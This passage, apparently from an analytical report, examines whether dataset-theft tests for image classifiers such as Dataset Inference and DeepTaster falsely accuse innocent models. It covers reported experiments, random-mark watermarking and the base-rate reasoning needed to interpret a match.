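This result covers only datasets with a weak signal and fairly strong noise, and it assumes that the owner must judge the suspect either guilty or innocent, using a threshold halfway between the two expected values. In the same linear model, Maini and colleagues' t-test would keep the rate of false accusations near the chosen limit, say 1%, and would usually be inconclusive. So the formula is better evidence that the test is weak when it uses few images than that it produces false accusations.

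For neural networks, Szyller and colleagues prove a different theorem, about two networks with the same structure trained on separate samples from one distribution. With probability at least one half, the networks' expected distances from the decision boundary differ by no more than a small amount at any given image. They conclude that Dataset Inference will produce false positives at least half the time. That doesn't quite follow, because the theorem compares two models on the same image, while the test compares two groups of images within one model. Even if an innocent model and a stolen one were practically identical, the test might clear both instead of flagging both.

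The experiments are more convincing. Szyller and colleagues randomly split the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into halves A and B. They trained the victim model on A and an innocent model on B, and used the CIFAR-10 test images as the unseen comparison group. They did the same with CIFAR-100. Each test used ten private images, and the table gives averages over five runs. A larger gap means the model's behavior on half A differs more from its behavior on the comparison images.

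| Model | Gap, CIFAR-10 | p-value | Gap, CIFAR-100 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim, trained on half A | 1.62 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.80 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Innocent, trained on half B | 1.14 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.32 | 10⁻² |
| Trained on the comparison images | −0.29 | 0.46 | −0.37 | 0.67 |

Dataset Inference wrongly identified the CIFAR-10 model as trained on stolen data with high confidence, and revealing more images increased that confidence. The CIFAR-100 result was borderline at a limit of 1%.

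The last row reproduces the control that Maini and colleagues used, a model trained on the comparison images. This model was easy to clear of theft because it had memorised the supposedly unseen images, which should push the gap in the opposite direction from theft. The original results therefore made theft look easier to detect than it would have with an innocent model that had seen neither group.

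The large gap for half B is still odd. That model had never seen half A or the test images, so memorisation can't explain the gap. Szyller and colleagues attribute the error to the similarity between models trained on the same distribution, but this doesn't explain a difference within a single model. A systematic difference between CIFAR-10's training and test images, or in how the software handled them, would explain it. An obvious check is to draw the comparison images from the training collection too. The researchers instead trained the scoring network on more data and then tried a larger one, but the false positives remained both times.

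The finding doesn't transfer directly to DeepTaster, which has no comparison group of images. But the theorem is arguably more worrying for DeepTaster than for Dataset Inference, because DeepTaster's verdict depends on how closely a suspect model resembles the victim models, and the theorem concerns that kind of resemblance. It covers distances from the decision boundary, not the frequencies of perturbations, so it doesn't prove that the spectra would match.

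### False accusations across architectures

The theorem requires two models with the same structure, but the errors also occur when the structures differ. In *Holmes*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) again split CIFAR-10 into disjoint halves. Starting from models pretrained on ImageNet, they fine-tuned a VGG16 on one half and a ResNet18 on the other. They also trained a second VGG16 on a noisy copy of the first VGG16's half. They then used Dataset Inference to test whether each model was stolen from a model trained on the other half.

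| Innocent suspect | Accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, second half | 92% | 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| VGG16, first half | 93% | 10⁻²⁸ |
| VGG16, noisy first half | 64% | 10⁻²¹ |

All three verdicts were wrong. The method flagged the VGG16 even after heavy noise had lowered its accuracy by almost 30 points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the models had learned "common features" from similar data. Three cases are too few to establish an error rate, and the experiment has no model trained on unrelated data for comparison. Their shared ImageNet training may also have made the three models more alike. But many commercial image classifiers start from an ImageNet-trained model, so an owner can't dismiss the problem as artificial.

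DeepTaster is probably less likely to falsely accuse a rival whose model has an unfamiliar architecture, because its classifier failed to flag even stolen models of that kind. This doesn't protect a rival who uses a familiar architecture such as ResNet18.

*Holmes* addresses this by training a classifier against a much closer control. The owner finds the training images that the victim model has learned best, since the model is most likely to have memorised details of those. The owner then retrains a copy of the victim on these images, giving each a visible mark and a wrong label. This should disrupt the memorised details while keeping what the model learned about the subject in general. The owner also trains a separate model on the dataset without the best-learned images. The classifier learns to distinguish the victim from this separate model by how each one's outputs differ from those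 of the retrained copy.

Like LiteGuard, the method detects copied models rather than stolen data, but a dataset owner could borrow the idea of training against close controls. If DeepTaster's classifier also learned from models trained on photographs chosen to resemble the owner's, it would have to find what distinguishes the owner's dataset from similar ones, if anything does.

### Innocent models that share training data

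Sun, Zhang and Li (2024), in *DeepCore*, tested several model fingerprints on what they call homologous models, which someone else has trained lawfully with a similar architecture or similar data. They split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 between the victim, an innocent developer and a thief in the ratio 2:2:1, and varied how much of the victim's data the innocent developer shared from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. The test included 21 innocent models and 80 stolen ones. The table gives the share of innocent models that each method flagged as stolen.

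| Method | What it compares | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaFinger | Answers to images that only copies should classify correctly | 65% | 94% |
| SAC-w | Correlations between outputs on images the victim gets wrong | 20% | 43% |
| SAC-m | Correlations between outputs on spliced images | 10% | 52% |
| FUAP | Effects of one perturbation applied to many images | 5% | 5% |
| DeepCore, best version for each dataset | Answers to images the victim classifies with extreme confidence | 0% | 4% |

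Sun and colleagues chose DeepCore's thresholds after seeing existing models' scores, so its figures may be optimistic. Their results for other methods are more useful, and show that a fingerprint can work well on stolen models and still wrongly flag most innocent ones. MetaFinger missed only 7% of the stolen CIFAR-10 models.

These figures aren't false positive rates for data theft, because a developer counted as innocent in this experiment may have used the victim's images. A dataset owner would call most models trained on those images stolen. Sun and colleagues report a single rate for all levels of overlap, so readers can't tell whether accusations rise with the number of shared images or are already common when the developers share none.

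Of the methods in the table, FUAP is the closest to DeepTaster because it also uses adversarial perturbations. It flagged few innocent models, even though some had been trained on much of the victim's data, so perturbation fingerprints can apparently differ even when models share training images. DeepTaster has to make a harder distinction, detecting shared images but not shared subject matter. No source found on this subject has tested whether spectral fingerprints can do this.

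### Why the false positive rate is hard to know

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes a more general argument. It focuses mainly on lawsuits over large generative models, but it applies to any test that infers training data from a model's behaviour.

1. To convince a judge, the owner must show that the test rarely accuses a model that did not use the data.
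2. This false positive rate is a probability over models: the share of those trained without the data that would still fail the test.
3. To estimate it, the owner needs a sample of such models, and they must resemble the suspect in everything except the data in dispute.
4. The owner doesn't know what else the suspect's developer used or how the training went, and retraining a very large model costs too much. The owner therefore can't obtain the sample or state the rate.

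In symbols, the rate is

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], with f drawn from the models trained on D₀

Here x is the disputed data, T is the test's measurement, and S is the set of results that count as theft. D₀ is the dataset the developer would have had without x. For DeepTaster, T is the theft image rate and S is all rates above 50%.

If a competitor has its own photographs, D₀ is those photographs. The 90 correct verdicts on benign CIFAR-10 controls don't estimate the 50% rule's error rate for this competitor's model, because the competitor would not have used handwritten digits or ImageNet in place of the stolen data.

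Taking more measurements on the suspect model doesn't help, because an investigator can't learn from one model how other innocent models would have behaved. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an example. Suppose that, without training on the target, half of all models would have a loss of 0 on it and half a loss of 1, while every other unseen example always has a loss of 1. An investigator who treats a low loss as proof of training will accuse half of all innocent models, but will find no errors when checking the method on other unseen examples.

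The fourth step of the argument is much weaker for small image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues accept that such tests are sound when researchers control the training data and can retrain the model, and retraining a ResNet18 takes little compute. The owner could collect several plausible substitutes for D₀, train many models on each, and report the highest error rate. The result would be approximate because the owner would still be guessing what data the competitor had.

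A competitor could give its photographs to a neutral expert, who would train new models on them and run DeepTaster on the results. If those models also had theft image rates of 80%, the original match would not be evidence of theft. The expert would also have to check that the photographs could have produced the suspect model, because a dishonest competitor could hand over a false set.

Theft is also harder to detect if the data was published, because a model can learn about the data from other sources. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A language model that never saw the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the web is full of articles about it. Similarly, if the company had published its photographs, a competitor's model might have learned from other people's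 copies or imitations of them. The company avoids most of this problem if it kept the photographs private.

### Marks chosen at random

An owner who acts before the theft can avoid having to sample innocent models. Zhang and colleagues propose that the owner choose a mark at random from a large set of candidates, add it to the data, and keep a record of the rest. To test a suspect, the owner ranks all the candidates by how familiar they seem to the model. If the model did not use the marked data, the chosen mark is no more likely than any other to rank near the top. The false positive rate is therefore at most

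k / |X|

where |X| is the number of candidates and k is the lowest rank that counts as a match. With 1,000 candidates and a rule that the chosen mark must be among the top ten, the rate is at most 1%. The owner's random choice supplies the probability, so it doesn't matter what the competitor trained on, as long as the choice had no influence on it.

*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) applies this principle to text. The owner secretly picks 250 random pairs of common words, and a language model edits the dataset so that the two words in each pair appear together more often. To test a suspect model, the owner has it generate thousands of short texts and counts how often pairs of words occur together. If the model never learned from the dataset, the secret pairs should stand out no more than other pairs.

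Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate pairs are secret, and 100 of the 1,000 occur together unusually often in the suspect's output. About five of the secret pairs should be among those 100 by chance. The probability of finding 15 or more by chance is below one in 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that this calculation limits false accusations for any model and any training method. They also tried 1,000 random keys on each of two unmarked models, and the false positive rates generally stayed below the chosen limits.

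Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four language models on marked versions of three datasets, with five keys for each combination of model and dataset, and detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs at the 5% significance level. In a further test on one of the datasets, the median result was significant at that level for all four models when marked text made up 3.3% of the training material, but only for the two larger models when it made up 0.7%.

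Their method works on text and would need a different kind of mark for photographs. The company could choose one of 1,000 faint patterns at random and add it to some of its images. The honest rival's photographs would not contain the pattern, however similar they were otherwise, so their similarity would no longer cause a match. However, a classifier might not retain such a faint pattern.

### A reason to investigate

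A test with an unknown error rate can still provide a useful lead. Rezaei and Liu argue that courts shouldn't treat membership tests like DNA matching, but that investigators can use them to decide where to look for further evidence. How strongly a match suggests theft depends on how likely theft was before the test.

Suppose the company screens 1,000 models, ten of which were trained on its data, and the test detects 90% of those ten but wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

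- Of the ten stolen models, it accuses nine.
- Of the 990 innocent models, it accuses about 50.

Only nine of about 59 accused models, or 15%, were trained on the stolen data. A match therefore raises the probability of theft from 1% to 15%, which might justify further investigation but not a lawsuit. The next table repeats the calculation for other cases, keeping the detection rate at 90%.

| Probability of theft before the test | False positive rate | Probability of theft after a match |
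|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |

If a former employee copied the files and joined the competitor shortly before its model appeared, the probability that the model was trained on the stolen data might be 50% before any test. A match would then be strong evidence if the false positive rate were 5%. But if 60% of honest rivals with similar photographs also matched, the test would add very little to what the company already knew.

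Even for unrelated datasets, DeepTaster's published results are consistent with a false positive rate of 3.3%. At that rate, the screening example would produce about 33 false accusations and at most ten correct ones.

Szyller and colleagues expect an owner to start with a cheap test that needs only the suspect model's outputs, and to go to court only if the result justifies the expense. DeepTaster is poorly suited to be that first test because it needs the model's gradients, which the owner may need a court order to get. As a screening tool, it works best for models that anyone can download.

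### The missing experiment

The design that Szyller and colleagues used for Dataset Inference would work for DeepTaster with few changes.

1. Split the CIFAR-10 training images at random into halves A and B, with equal numbers from each class.
2. Train victim models on half A with the three usual architectures, and build DeepTaster's classifier from their spectra.
3. Train two new groups of suspect models with the same architectures and settings, one on half A and the other on half B. Start every model from different random weights.
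4. Compute the perturbations from CIFAR-10's separate test images, so that the seeds are equally unfamiliar to both groups.
5. Compare the theft image rates of the two groups, then repeat everything with new random splits.

The two groups of models would differ only in which photographs they were trained on. If only half A's models matched, DeepTaster would be detecting particular images. If both groups matched equally often, it would be detecting the kind of data, and could wrongly flag an honest rival's model as trained on stolen data.

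When Park and colleagues trained suspects on half of CIFAR-10, the theft image rate averaged 64%, and the test flagged six of ten. In the second case, if the spectra contain no trace of individual photographs, models trained on half B should have a similar rate, and the test would flag roughly 60% of them. If the spectra depend entirely on individual photographs, these models' theft image rates should be close to those of the other benign models, around 10% or less.

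Ten models in each group would not be enough. The rates for suspects trained on half of CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, so an experiment with ten models per group would reliably detect only a difference of about 36 points or more. With 50 per group, it could detect a difference of about 16 points. Testing three architectures would then require 300 suspect models for each split, which is a lot of training but feasible for networks of this size.

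The researchers could also vary the overlap between the halves in steps of 10%, as Sun and colleagues did. If every training set were the same size and the theft image rate rose steadily with the number of shared images, that would be good evidence that the images themselves matter.

Random halves of one collection are more alike than most real datasets would be, because two companies that photograph the same objects will use different cameras, lighting and backgrounds. Nearly identical distributions do occur, though, and Szyller and colleagues give the example of two firms that buy synthetic data from the same vendor. To test the more ordinary case, a third group of suspect models could be trained on ImageNet photographs of CIFAR-10's ten classes, shrunk to 32 pixels. If this group rarely matched while half B's models often did, DeepTaster would be detecting how the CIFAR-10 photographs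 were selected and processed. That would protect most honest competitors from false accusations, even if the spectra contained no trace of any individual photograph.
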